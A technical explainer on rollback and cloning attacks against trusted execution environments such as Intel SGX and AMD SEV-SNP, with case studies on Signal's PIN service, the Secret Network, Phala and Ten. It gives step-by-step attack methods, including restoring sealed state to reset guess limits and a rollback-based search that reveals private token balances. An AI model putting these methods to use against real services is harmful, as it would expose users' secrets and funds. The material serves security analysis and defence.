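# Rollback, forking and state continuity attacks on trusted execution environments

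## What the host controls and what the hardware protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Cloud companies rent out machines with TEEs to customers who want to process data without showing it to the cloud company. The industry calls this confidential computing. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, lists key vaults, machine learning, auctions and contact discovery for messaging apps among the uses of confidential computing. The *host* is everything around the TEE: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and whoever operates the machine. Security analyses of TEEs usually assume that the host is hostile.

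The hardware protects a program only while it runs. The program's memory is lost when it stops, so any data it needs later must be saved on storage that the host controls. In a *rollback attack*, the host returns an old copy of the saved data, and the program restarts from that earlier state. In a *cloning attack*, the host runs several copies of one program and divides the inputs among them. Researchers call both *forking attacks* because they give one program two inconsistent histories. The host can carry out either attack without breaking any encryption.

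Suppose an AI developer sells a model that runs on a customer's own server. The model is stored encrypted on the server's disk, and only a program inside a TEE holds the key. The customer has paid for 1,000 queries, and the developer wants the program to stop answering after that. The server works without a connection to the developer, so the program keeps the count itself. For each query, it subtracts one from the allowance, saves the new figure to disk in encrypted form and returns the answer. The customer is the host, and has administrator rights, full access to the disk and control of the power.

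### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create TEEs that hold a single program, or the sensitive part of one. Intel calls such a TEE an *enclave*, and the word also refers to the program inside it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the isolation works. The operating system loads the enclave's code into a reserved region of memory. The processor then records which memory page belongs to which enclave and aborts any attempt to reach those pages from outside, even by the operating system. Intel has deprecated SGX on desktop processors but still offers it on server chips.

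A *confidential virtual machine* is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Developers can move existing software into one with fewer changes, but they have to trust more code. In the 2025 edition of Kisand and Randmets's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, Kisand points out that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel and many ordinary programs and third-party libraries. A rollback can also do more damage to a confidential virtual machine, since its saved state can be an entire disk. Angel and colleagues describe a host that returns a virtual machine to an older operating system with a known vulnerability.

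### What attestation signs

The developer in the example has to send the model's key to a machine that somebody else controls, and needs evidence of what is running there. *Attestation* provides this evidence through a hardware-signed statement of which code runs in a TEE and on what platform. Intel's engineers described the SGX procedure in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013). While the host loads an enclave, the processor logs the contents, position and security flags of every page. It then computes a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the log changes. This hash, called MRENCLAVE, identifies the exact code. A second hash, MRSIGNER, is computed from the public key of whoever signed the enclave, normally its developer.

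The developer's server then sends a random challenge. The enclave generates a temporary public key and puts a hash of that key and its response to the challenge into a free field of its report. A special enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs it. The developer verifies the signature, compares MRENCLAVE with the expected value, and sends the model's key encrypted under the temporary public key. The host carries all of these messages but can't read the model's key.

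SEV-SNP similarly produces a signed report. AMD's firmware specification lists the report's fields, including a launch measurement, the security policy, firmware versions, 64 bytes of guest-supplied data, and an identifier that stays with one running instance for its lifetime.

The processor fixes MRENCLAVE before the enclave executes its first instruction, and AMD's measurement is also taken at launch, so nothing the program later reads from disk affects either value. An enclave that has loaded a stale allowance of 1,000 has the same attested identity as one that has loaded the current allowance of 12. The random challenge proves that the attestation is recent, but not that the data is. An enclave could put a hash of its current state in the free field, but that helps only if the verifier already knows what the latest state should be.

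### How the processor derives a sealing key

*Sealing* means encrypting and authenticating state under a key derived from the platform and the enclave's identity, so that the host can store the result. As Intel (2016) explains, the factory burns a set of secret keys into each processor, one of which Intel itself does not know. When an enclave asks for a sealing key, the processor combines this secret with the enclave's identity. Roughly:

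*K* = KDF(chip secret, code identity, security version)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key that looks random to anyone who lacks the secret. A different program, or the same program on a different chip, gets a different *K*.

The developer chooses which enclave identity is used to derive the sealing key. With MRENCLAVE, only the identical build can open the data, so an updated version can't. With MRSIGNER, later versions from the same signer can also open it, and potentially the signer's other products can too. Intel's simplified sealing function uses MRSIGNER by default. The security version limits the damage from old bugs because an enclave can derive the keys of older versions but not newer ones.

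On SEV-SNP, the guest requests a derived key from the firmware. The firmware mixes the launch measurement into the key only if the guest asks for this. The key is derived either from a secret unique to the chip or from a key that AMD derives for a particular cloud provider and firmware version. A sealing key derived from the provider's key is not tied to one machine. Kisand wrote in February 2025 that TDX provides no sealing, but the module specification that Intel (2025) published that September has a section on it, so a designer should check whether the installed version supports it.

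The inputs to the SGX formula stay the same when the program restarts, so that the program can derive the same key and reopen its sealed files. That key also decrypts older versions of those files.

### What the host can still do

The hardware prevents the customer, as host, from reading the model's key out of the enclave's memory, altering the code without changing its measurement, or creating a sealed file that records 5,000 remaining queries. If the sealing key is bound to the chip, the sealed file is also useless on another server. The host still has several other powers.

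- The host starts and stops the program, and picks the moment. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, assume an adversary who controls the power supply and can force a reboot at any point, even in the middle of protected code. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, add that the host allots processor time, memory and network bandwidth, so it can also delay a program without ending it.
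- The host answers every read from storage. It can return the right file, a damaged file, no file at all, or a file from last week.
- The host carries the network traffic, and can drop or change any message to or from the TEE. An encrypted connection exposes a changed message. A dropped one looks the same as a slow network.
- The host can launch more instances. On SGX, as Briongos and colleagues note, only the machine's resources limit how many enclaves with the same code run at once, and all of them can open the same sealed data.

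These powers are hard to take away from the host. Something has to schedule the processor, run the disk and restart the machine after a power cut, and leaving that work to the host keeps the trusted code small enough to inspect.

### Why genuine data need not be the latest data

Sealing relies on authenticated encryption. The program stores the encrypted data with a tag computed from the data and the key. When it reads the file back, it recomputes the tag, and the two tags won't match if even one bit of the file has changed. The host can't produce a matching tag without the key, so a file that passes the check came from a program with that key.

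Now suppose the enclave has saved its allowance after every query. The disk has held a series of files, *c*₁₀₀₀, *c*₉₉₉ and so on down to *c*₀, each with a correct tag under *K*. At restart the host can supply any of these 1,001 files and the check will pass, because it uses only the key and the file, neither of which depends on whether a later file exists. Putting a version number or date inside the file doesn't help, because an old file contains the old number and the freshly started enclave has nothing to compare it with. The check doesn't establish *freshness*, the property that data read back is the latest version written. To get freshness, the program needs information stored outside the file, where the host cannot reset it.

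The customer can therefore attack the example by copying the sealed file on the first day, using up the 1,000 queries, stopping the enclave, putting the copy back and starting the enclave again. Restoring the copy *r* times gives the customer 1,000 × (*r* + 1) answers for one purchase. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) classes this as an offline attack, meaning one made while the TEE is not running, and rates such attacks as harder to detect than those on a live system.

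*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) models a program that starts in state *s*₀ and computes each new state from the previous state and an input. With inputs *i*₁ and *i*₂, an honest run gives *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and then *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *i*₂). If the host stops the program after the first step and restores *s*₀, the next input gives *s*₂′ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂) instead. This is an ordinary state, the one the program would have reached had *i*₁ never arrived, but the host may still have the answer to *i*₁. Rollback is therefore useful against anything that limits attempts. The messaging service Signal, for example, lets users recover secret data with a short PIN and counts wrong guesses inside a TEE. Angel and colleagues describe how a malicious cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

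Rollback differs from the older *replay attack*, in which an adversary resends a recorded message. Parno and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the recipient's own state is reverted. In a replay, the recipient's state is current, so a recipient that remembers past messages can reject the repeat. A rollback returns the recipient to an earlier state, which erases the memory it would need to detect the repeat.

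### State continuity

A stateful TEE program needs *state continuity*, meaning that after an interruption it resumes in the state it was in before. Parno and colleagues defined this property in 2011 and split it into two requirements.

The safety half models the program as a state machine, a set of permitted states with permitted moves between them. An adversary must not be able to force it into an invalid state, or into a valid state by an invalid move. An allowance of −5 would be an invalid state. A rollback causes the second kind of violation, such as returning the allowance from 400 to 1,000, a valid state, without a new purchase.

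The liveness half requires that a crash never leave the program unable to continue. A simple defence against rollback can violate this requirement. In this defence, the enclave also records each change in a tamper-proof counter and refuses any file that doesn't match the counter. If the power fails after the counter has moved but before the new file reaches the disk, no file will ever match, and the customer permanently loses the model. Memoir, built by Parno and colleagues, avoids this by letting the program safely repeat its last request. TEE hardware still provides no such guarantee by itself. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery design for groups of TEE machines that vote on a shared record, is motivated by this gap, because a machine rolled back after voting can vote again.

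Neither half covers denial of service. Parno and colleagues exclude it because the adversary could always turn off the computer, and Reshetova and Bilbao exclude it for much the same reason. The liveness requirement protects an honest host from losing its state in a crash, but no software can make a hostile host keep a machine running. Angel and colleagues conclude that the trusted code only has to guarantee safety, because an honest provider will look after availability for its own sake.

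The exclusion does little harm to the developer of the metered model, since a customer who unplugs the server gets no answers. It matters more when the developer needs something to happen on the customer's machine. For example, if the developer withdraws a licence by sending a message, the customer can block the message and keep using the model. The design therefore has to stop the service when the developer's messages stop arriving.

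### The assumption of intact hardware

Work on rollback normally assumes that the processor does what its maker promises. Parno and colleagues exclude attackers who physically read memory or examine the processor's registers, and Wilde and colleagues exclude side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces. Returning an old file at restart is a different attack from physical replay on the memory bus, in which a device wired between the processor and the memory chips feeds old memory contents to a running program.

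Angel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that anyone who runs a TEE in a provider's cloud has already accepted it. That is reasonable for a large data centre, where the realistic threat is a compromised administrator account. It is much harder to justify for the model on the customer's server, because the customer owns the machine and can open the case. Intel now documents a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a remote party establish who physically controls the hardware. A developer could use it to withhold a key from machines controlled by anyone it has not approved, but in this example the developer has already agreed to let the customer control the machine.

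## Listing the state that a rollback would reset

A security review of a stateful TEE service can start with a list of every value that the program saves and later reads back. For each value, the reviewer asks what the host would gain by restoring an earlier version. In the metered model, restoring an old allowance gives the customer free answers, while restoring an old copy of the encrypted model file has no effect because the file never changes.

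The list should include more than counters. Angel and colleagues mention revoked certificates and changes to access rights, where a rollback restores withdrawn permissions. The list should also include deletions. If a program erases a key after its last permitted use, an older copy of the saved state still contains the key.

### Tracing a rollback

The host gains from a rollback through the program's outputs. The rule *g* computes each output, and the rule *f* computes the next state. From state *s*₀, the program answers input *i*₁ with *o*₁ = *g*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and moves to *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁). After the host restores *s*₀, the program answers *i*₂ with *o*₂′ = *g*(*s*₀, *i*₂), as though *i*₁ had never arrived.

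The final state reflects only *i*₂, but the host holds both outputs. Suppose the customer has one query left, so *s*₀ = 1. The enclave answers the first question and saves *s*₁ = 0. In an honest run, it would refuse the second question. After the rollback, the allowance is 1 again, so the enclave answers and saves 0. The customer now has two answers, but the saved state is the same as it would be after one query.

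The host can also send the same input twice. It gains nothing from this if the program always gives the same output, but it can gain a lot if the program uses fresh random numbers each time.

### Guessing a PIN

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the program locks an account after ten wrong guesses, someone has a 0.1% chance of guessing a random PIN. But an attacker who controls the host can copy the sealed state before the first guess, make ten guesses, stop the program, restore the copy and try the next ten. This finds any PIN within 1,000 runs, and a random PIN in about 500 on average. If a restart takes ten seconds, trying every PIN takes under three hours.

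Signal's PIN service, called secure value recovery, faces this threat. Signal accepts PINs as short as four digits. According to Signal's support page, the PIN lets users who lose a phone recover their profile, settings, contacts and block list, but not their message history.

Signal's developers decided against storing the guess counts in an encrypted table on disk because an attacker could copy the disk, use up the guesses and restore the copy as often as necessary (jlund, 2019, *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*). Signal therefore keeps the counts in the enclave's memory and never writes them to disk. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version of the service, SVR3, which Signal was rolling out in July 2024 while the second was in production. SVR3 does not use sealing. Its servers get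 no information about whether a guess was right, so they count every attempt and delete the user's key material when the count reaches the limit.

This design leaves the host no sealed count to restore, but a crash erases that machine's copy of the data, so Signal keeps further copies on other machines. If too many machines fail together, the secrets are lost. Signal accepts this risk in the project's documentation, preferring to lose every secret rather than leak one. The harm is limited because most users still have a working phone that can make a new backup. Connell and colleagues also consider an attacker with physical access who rolls back the enclave's memory itself. Keeping data off the disk does not prevent this attack.

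### Averaging away the noise that protects privacy

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. The program adds random noise to each answer, so that each possible answer is nearly as likely whether or not a particular person's record is in the data. Each answer still leaks a little information, so the program stops answering when the total leakage reaches a limit called the *privacy budget*.

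A rollback restores the budget. It also lets the host run the same query again with new noise, as Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, point out. Let the true answer be *a*, and let run *j* return *a* + *n*ⱼ, where the noise terms are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of *k* runs is

*a* + (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)/*k*.

The variance of the sum is *k*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves σ²/*k*. The noise in the average therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*.

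Suppose a hospital's program reports how many patients have a certain diagnosis, adding noise with standard deviation σ = 20. A single answer is often off by 20 or more. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 2, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2, at which point rounding the average almost always gives the exact number. Each run starts from the same saved privacy budget, so the final record shows only one query. If one query has a privacy loss of ε, simple addition gives a total loss of at most *k*ε over *k* runs.

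A programmer could defeat averaging by computing the noise from the query and a fixed secret, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the host could still restore the budget and ask different questions. Jin and colleagues (2024), who designed the ElephantDP system to protect privacy budgets, show that an attacker who gets around the budget this way can obtain enough answers to reconstruct the secret data, even when the code runs in a TEE.

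The program's running time can leak information too. Kirschte and colleagues trained a model many times on small datasets and found that adding a single record measurably changed the running time. A host that can repeat a computation can time it repeatedly, even if the program withholds every answer after the first. Kirschte and colleagues therefore limit the computation rather than the release of its result.

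### Spending a balance twice

A digital wallet that runs in a TEE on its owner's computer might hold 100 euros and sign payment messages that shops accept without contacting a bank. The owner can copy the sealed state, pay 100 euros to one shop, restore the copy and pay 100 euros to another, with a genuine signature each time. With *r* restores the owner can spend 100 × (*r* + 1) euros, and the shops find out only when they try to collect the money.

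The attack works because the wallet approves payments using its own copy of the balance. If a bank keeps the balance and checks each payment before the shop hands over the goods, the attacker gains nothing by restoring an old copy of the wallet's state. A reviewer should therefore note, for each value, whether a party outside the host's control holds the current version and checks it before acting.

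### Old data, old messages and old programs

Designers sometimes propose a version check as a defence against rollback, so it helps to separate three attacks that all reuse something old.

| What the host reuses | What goes wrong | Usual check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old message | The program carries out one request twice | The recipient keeps a sequence number | A recipient that has itself returned to an older state |
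| Old saved data | The program resumes from an earlier state | The program compares the data with a record that the host cannot reset | Bugs in the program |
| An old program version | A bug that the developer has fixed comes back | The loader refuses versions below a minimum | Old data given to the current version |

An attacker can also make stored data stale by replaying an old message. Angel and colleagues describe a storage provider that reapplies an earlier write request from the program, so that the old value becomes the newest entry. Their program signs each entry together with its position in the log, which exposes an entry in the wrong position.

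Reinstalling an old program version is often called rollback too, but *software downgrade* is a clearer name. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer studied it on Android phones, where small signed programs called trusted applications handle tasks such as fingerprint login and disk encryption. After a manufacturer fixes a bug in one of these programs, an attacker may still have the old version, and its signature is still valid. A phone can reject the old version by keeping a minimum version number in protected storage. The loader refuses any program with a lower number in its signed header and accepts the rest, first raising the stored minimum if the program's number is higher.

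The check works only if the manufacturer raises the number after a security fix, which manufacturers often fail to do. Busch and colleagues collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images and looked for 37 known vulnerabilities. They found 2,582 cases in which a phone would still load a vulnerable version, and 265 of these remained on the latest firmware. They also broke into two TEE platforms on fully updated phones.

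Even a perfectly maintained version check would not protect the metered model. The version number changes only when the developer releases an update, perhaps a few times a year, while the allowance changes with every query. The customer can therefore run the current program with last week's allowance, and the loader will accept it because the version number matches. The SGX security version has the same limitation because it also changes only with updates.

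### Reading private balances on the Secret Network

In *SGXonerated*, Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a rollback against the Secret Network, a blockchain with real users. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. The Secret Network's programs run in SGX enclaves on its nodes, and its private tokens are meant to hide how much each person owns and transfers. The most popular of these tokens had handled more than a million transactions.

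Anybody could run a node and so host an enclave. The enclave stored account balances as separate encrypted records in a database on the host's disk. An authentication tag tied each value to its record, so the host could not put one person's balance into another's account, but the host could return an older value of the same record. The enclave did not check whether the network had accepted a transaction before running it. Transactions carried sequence numbers to prevent replay, but only code outside the enclave checked them, and the host could switch that code off.

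Jean-Louis and colleagues modified the host's code so that the host could save the database, run a transaction privately and restore any record. With these changes, the host can find the amount *T* of somebody's transfer.

1. It returns an empty record for the sender's balance, which the enclave reads as zero.
2. It runs a transfer of *P* tokens from the attacker's account to the sender.
3. It runs the victim's encrypted transaction. The transaction succeeds if *P* is at least *T* and fails otherwise.
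4. It restores the records and tries another *P*, halving the range of possible amounts each time.

The enclave reveals only whether a transfer went through, but the host can test this repeatedly from the same starting state. Amounts are 128-bit numbers, so about 128 rounds are enough to find any of them.

The attacker needs a balance larger than *T* and can create one by spending the same money twice. Account 1 sends its whole balance *B* to account 2. The host restores the old record of account 1, so both accounts hold *B*, and account 2 sends *B* back. Account 1 then holds 2*B*. Repeating this at most 128 times produces the largest balance the system can represent, 2¹²⁸ − 1.

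With that balance, the host can also find out how many tokens any account holds. It sends *P* tokens to the victim, whose balance is *B*. The contract rejects the transfer if *B* + *P* reaches 2¹²⁸, so another 128-round search, this time over *P*, reveals *B* exactly. Jean-Louis and colleagues used the same method to find the worst price a trader would accept on a token exchange, which would let an attacker buy just ahead of the trader and profit from the price change. Each round of that search took about 0.4 seconds.

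The invented money existed only in the attacker's private copy, and the other nodes, which kept the real balances, would have rejected any attempt to spend it. The network's shared record therefore prevented theft but not spying, because the enclave decrypted and ran transactions without first checking that record. The attack needed no flaw in SGX and no deposit, and somebody renting an ordinary cloud machine could have carried it out. The project's documentation had listed transaction replay under theoretical attacks.

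After Jean-Louis and colleagues reported the problem, the developers made the enclave check that the network had accepted a transaction before running it. When the paper appeared, the enclave still did not compare database values with the hash of the current state that the network publishes in each block, so a host could still rewind all or part of the database. How much this gap weakened privacy was an open question. Oasis, a similar platform, already kept such a hash inside its enclaves.

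### A test for state that is safe to lose or repeat

Protecting every value against rollback takes time and money, and many values don't need it. A value needs no protection if the answer to each of these questions is no.

- Does any earlier value allow something that the current one forbids?
- Could the host learn more by running the program again from the earlier value, with a different input or new random numbers?
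- Could the program repeat something that must happen only once, such as a payment?
- If the file is missing, does the program start with a default that gives the host an advantage?

The last question matters because the host can always delete a file. If a program creates a new allowance of 1,000 whenever it finds no saved one, the host can reset the allowance by deleting the file, even if the program checks every file perfectly. A reviewer should also ask the questions about each record separately, assuming everything else stays current, because the Secret Network attack rolled back individual balances.

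Here is how the test might come out for a server running the metered model.

| Saved value | What an old or missing copy does | Needs protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining allowance | Gives free answers | Yes |
| List of withdrawn licences | Restores a withdrawn licence | Yes |
| Usage log that the developer bills from | Hides queries from the bill | Yes |
| Message counter used in encryption | Makes the program encrypt two messages with the same key and counter, which can expose their contents | Yes, unless each start uses a new key |
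| Encrypted model file that never changes | Stops the service if missing | No |
| Temporary files that the program can recompute | Slows the next start | No |

The designer can often shorten the list by changing the program. For example, a server that creates a new random encryption key each time it starts can begin the message counter at zero and never has to save it.

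## Checking whether the host can run several copies

Suppose the metered model rejects every old file, which prevents rollback. The customer can still start ten copies of the enclave at once. Each copy loads the current file, which shows 1,000 remaining queries, and answers 1,000 queries. In general, *n* copies that each load an allowance of *Q* can answer *nQ* queries. A check for stale files does not detect this, because every copy started from the latest data.

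For each value on the list of exposed state, the reviewer should therefore also ask what the host would gain if two running programs held that value at the same time.

### What SGX blocks and what it allows

Live cloning copies a running program together with its memory, while non-live cloning copies only the code and saved data, then starts the program afresh. SGX blocks live cloning because the processor assigns each encrypted memory page to one enclave, and the host cannot assign a copy of that page to another enclave. Sealing the saved data to the chip blocks non-live cloning across machines.

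Neither mechanism prevents non-live cloning on a single machine. Briongos and colleagues explain that enclaves loaded from the same binary share both MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, so they derive the same sealing key. Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot tell such enclaves apart.

This matters for any secret the developer sends. In the example, the developer attests one enclave and gives it the model's key, and the enclave seals the key so that it can restart without help. Every other copy on that server can then unseal the key without contacting the developer, who has seen only one attestation. If the enclave kept the key only in memory, each new copy would have to request it from the developer, who could limit the number of copies by refusing.

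On SEV-SNP, even copies on different machines belonging to the cloud provider could open the same file if the guest seals its data under a key derived from the provider's key.

### A survey of 72 applications

In *No Forking Way* (2023), Briongos, Karame and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications for vulnerability to both rollback and cloning, and published a longer account of the results in January 2026. They took the applications from two public lists of SGX projects and left out libraries, frameworks and projects without documentation. For each application, they studied the published design, checked whether it sealed any state, and worked out what an attacker could do with old state or extra copies. They counted an application as vulnerable only if the attack gave the attacker something useful, which excluded attacks that merely stopped the service.

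Cloning worked against 14 of the 72, or about 20%. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters, stored numbers that can only go up, which protected them against rollback. Another seven sealed no state, so the host had nothing to roll back. The remaining four were open to both attacks. A design that prevents rollback by either method may therefore still be vulnerable to cloning.

Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. None of the seven machine learning projects was vulnerable, but that depends on what state a program keeps. If any of them added a limit on queries, the host would have a reason to run several copies to get around it.

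The 20% figure describes mostly research prototypes, and Briongos and colleagues mostly analyzed the designs without testing them. They found no complete open-source implementation for 42 of the 72, and 55 of the 148 projects in the categories they considered lacked proper design documentation. They built a working attack against one application. The figure is good evidence that designers overlook cloning, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how many commercial services have the flaw.

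### How an attacker uses the copies

The 14 vulnerable applications fall into three groups.

| What the host does with the copies | Applications | State saved by those applications |
|---|---|---|
| Shows different clients different data | 5 | None that survives a restart |
| Starts several copies from one saved state | 7 | Sealed, with a counter in 3 cases |
| Separates users who rely on being mixed together | 2 | None |

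A host can show clients different data by running two enclaves of Aria, an encrypted cloud data store. Aria gives each record a counter, and the enclave's memory holds a hash covering all the counters, so the host can't swap in an old record. Suppose two employees share a set of customer records, and the host connects each to a different enclave. Both employees attest their enclave successfully. When one corrects an address, the other still sees the old address. Each enclave's counters match its own history, so neither enclave detects a problem.

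Applications that save their state give the host more opportunities to attack, because all the copies inherit whatever the program sealed before they started. One example is BI-SGX, a service for computing on private data. Data owners upload records, and researchers later ask the enclave to analyse a record by its number. In the original version, the enclave did not seal the number with the record, so the host could answer a request with any record. Other researchers proposed a fix in which the enclave takes each new number from a monotonic counter and seals it with the data.

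Briongos and colleagues implemented the repair and then broke it with two copies. If the counter stands at 7, the attack goes as follows.

1. The host gives one record to copy A and a different record to copy B.
2. Copy A increments the counter to 8, and the host pauses it.
3. Copy B increments the counter to 9.
4. The host lets both continue. Both read the counter, get 9, and seal their records under that number.

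The host now has two genuine records numbered 9 and can return either. The researchers synchronised the copies by hand, but an attacker could do this with SGX-Step, a tool that interrupts an enclave after a chosen instruction. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to take cloning into account in later releases.

PrivaTube, a video service, shows how copies can defeat anonymity. Its enclaves relay requests from many viewers at once, so that the operator of a video server can't tell who asked for what. But a malicious operator can start a separate enclave for each viewer, so that every request leaving an enclave belongs to the one viewer connected to it. Viewers still receive the right videos and can't tell how many others share their enclave.

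### Why a check at start-up fails

Suppose the developer of the metered model adds a monotonic counter. The sealed file records an allowance of 1,000 and the counter value 7. When the enclave starts, it compares the recorded value with the counter's current value and refuses to run if they differ.

The customer starts copies A and B before either has answered a question. Both read 7 from the file and 7 from the counter, so both pass. If each then counts down in its own memory, the customer gets 2,000 answers.

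Briongos and colleagues point out that a program with working rollback protection is open to cloning only while two copies run between the same two state updates. If copy A has saved an allowance of 990 and moved the counter to 8 before copy B starts, copy B can only load 990. A start-up check therefore leaves the program exposed from when it loads its state until it next updates the counter. A program that updates the counter only when it shuts down is exposed the whole time it runs.

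Before each answer, a copy must increment the counter and check that the result is one more than its stored value. Incrementing alone was not enough in the repaired BI-SGX. Suppose copies A and B both have 7 stored. A increments the counter, reads 8 and answers. B then increments it, reads 9 instead of 8, and stops. If the host makes both copies increment before either reads, both read 9 and stop. The copies can never both read 8, because whichever increments last reads at least 9. Each counter value therefore permits at most one answer, and *n* copies together can serve no more than *Q* queries.

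This argument assumes that the host can't forge the counter's replies, which depends on the counter hardware. The enclave must also save its new state and update the counter in a safe order, so that a crash doesn't leave the file and the counter permanently mismatched.

The program must run the check before every output that depends on its state, including answers that change nothing, because a database copy with old records can mislead a client who only reads. The design must also account for a host that pauses the program between the check and the output. With the counter, a paused answer has already used up its counter value, so the host gains nothing by pausing. A program that only queries whether it is the only copy is easier to attack, since the host can pause it right after a favourable reply and start another copy.

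### Attacks on three blockchain systems

Using a blockchain does not necessarily protect a TEE against copies, even though the blockchain's nodes agree on one order of events. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain systems that use TEEs and demonstrated attacks on Phala, the Secret Network and Ten, all of which were in production or close to it.

Phala runs each smart contract, a program whose state the blockchain tracks, in an enclave on a worker node. Software on the worker, called a relayer, feeds new blocks to the enclave. Suppose a transaction changes a contract's stored value from false to true. Before the transaction arrives, the host starts a second copy of the enclave and turns off that copy's relayer. When a client then asks for the value, the host passes the encrypted query to the isolated copy, which decrypts it and answers "false". Workers send regular heartbeats to show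 that they are running, but only a separate group of nodes, the gatekeepers, checks them, and the isolated enclave cannot tell that it has fallen behind.

The survey of 72 applications had rated Phala as protected by its blockchain against cloning. Three of the survey's four researchers also worked on the later study that found this attack. The blockchain orders transactions, but clients' queries bypass it and go straight to the worker. A reviewer should therefore check each kind of request separately.

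The Secret Network attack also targets queries, but the host copies a contract instead of an enclave. A client encrypts the question and a hash of the contract's code but leaves the contract's address readable. The host creates a second contract with the same code at another address, leaves its state out of date, and changes the address in the client's query to match. The enclave confirms that the code hash matches and answers from the wrong contract. *Case Studies*, the researchers' web page about the attacks, recommends cryptographically binding the address to the query so the enclave can detect the change.

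Ten processes transactions in batches and records them on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. To decide who submits the next batch, each enclave draws a random number and the lowest wins. Ten resists rollback because Ethereum rejects a batch based on an outdated block. But a host can run many copies on the current block and submit only the batch with the lowest number. If *N* other enclaves each draw one number and the attacker runs *k* copies, every draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the attacker wins with probability

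*k*/(*N* + *k*).

A host competing against nine other enclaves wins 10% of the time with one copy, 50% with nine copies, and 91% with 91 copies. All the copies hold the latest state.

### What the projects have changed

On 10 July 2024, the researchers told all three projects about the attacks. *Case Studies* records that Ten acknowledged a potential attack vector, and that Phala and the Secret Network had not acknowledged the problem when the researchers wrote the page. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *When trust becomes a vulnerability*, one project, which the university did not name, later fixed the vulnerability, and the other two were still working on it.

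Phala replied publicly in April 2025 with *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks*. Its security team rated the problem as low severity and promised to add a block height or timestamp to query responses, so that clients could judge how recent an answer is. The team planned to include this in a regular upgrade and advised customers to move to Phala Cloud, a newer service whose queries don't depend on blockchain synchronisation.

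Part of Phala's case for the low rating is weak. The team argued that workers sign each response together with a random number from the client, which prevents a worker from resending an old response. But an isolated copy can sign a new random number and still answer from old state. The team also said that its software kit checks synchronisation when a client initialises. This is a better defence, but a check made only then may miss a host that redirects later queries to another copy.

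Phala (2025) announced in September that it was ending its use of SGX and moving to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing because of WireTap, a physical attack that extracts SGX's attestation keys. Changing hardware to avoid this attack does not limit how many copies a host can start.

Secret Network's later security work also addressed other problems. Its proposal for version 1.18 describes tests of upgrades between enclaves that seal their data to MRENCLAVE. Sealing to MRENCLAVE does not limit copies, because they all have the same MRENCLAVE. After the physical attacks on SGX, the project stopped admitting new nodes and introduced a list of approved ones, according to *WireTap and Battering RAM Risks*, a summary by the security firm Hacken. Fewer people can now run a node, but an approved operator could still redirect a query unless the enclave checks the address. Anyone relying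 on one of these systems may want to ask its developers which version fixes cloning.

### Four defences and what they cost

Wilde and colleagues sort the existing defences into four types.

A *stateless enclave* keeps nothing between runs, so the host can't roll it back. But it also can't keep track of an allowance or a balance from one run to the next, and it needs another source for its keys after every restart. If it always gives the same output for the same input, running extra copies is harmless too.

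An enclave with a *short-lived identity* creates a random identifier or key pair when it starts and keeps it only in memory. Clients or a ledger record which identity is active and ignore all others, so a second copy can't take the first one's place. Ten could use this defence by tracking enclave identities in its Ethereum contract. The registrar must also limit how many identities one machine may register, or the host will register every copy. A crash destroys the identity, so the enclave has to register a new one when it restarts. Any saved data still needs protection against rollback.

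With a *fixed set of clients*, the users themselves detect inconsistencies by comparing what the enclave has told them. For example, the two employees using Aria would notice that their copies of an address differed. This works for a small group whose members trust each other and have a secure procedure for adding and removing people, but it doesn't suit a public service.

The last defence is to *order state through the ledger*. The enclave accepts an input only after the ledger has recorded it, and processes inputs in the recorded order. This can stop both rollback and cloning, but every request has to wait for the ledger, which limits throughput. Some blockchains also split temporarily into competing versions, and an enclave that acts too early may use a version that is later discarded.

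Three of these defences (stateless enclaves, fixed client sets and ledger ordering) can fail when the program's outputs are random. Copies of a deterministic program will agree if they receive the same inputs in the same order, but if the program draws random numbers, the host can run several up-to-date copies and keep the output it prefers, as in the attack on Ten. Two of the repairs suggested for Phala have the same weakness. Exchanging heartbeats between enclaves and including the block height in each answer would both expose a copy that has fallen behind, but not two current copies.

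The metered server in the example has no connection to a ledger or to the developer, so it must limit copies using only what is available on the machine.

### Detecting copies through the processor's cache

CloneBuster, which Briongos and colleagues designed for SGX, lets an enclave look for copies of itself without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all the cores share. The cache is divided into many sets, each of which holds 16 blocks of data on the test machine.

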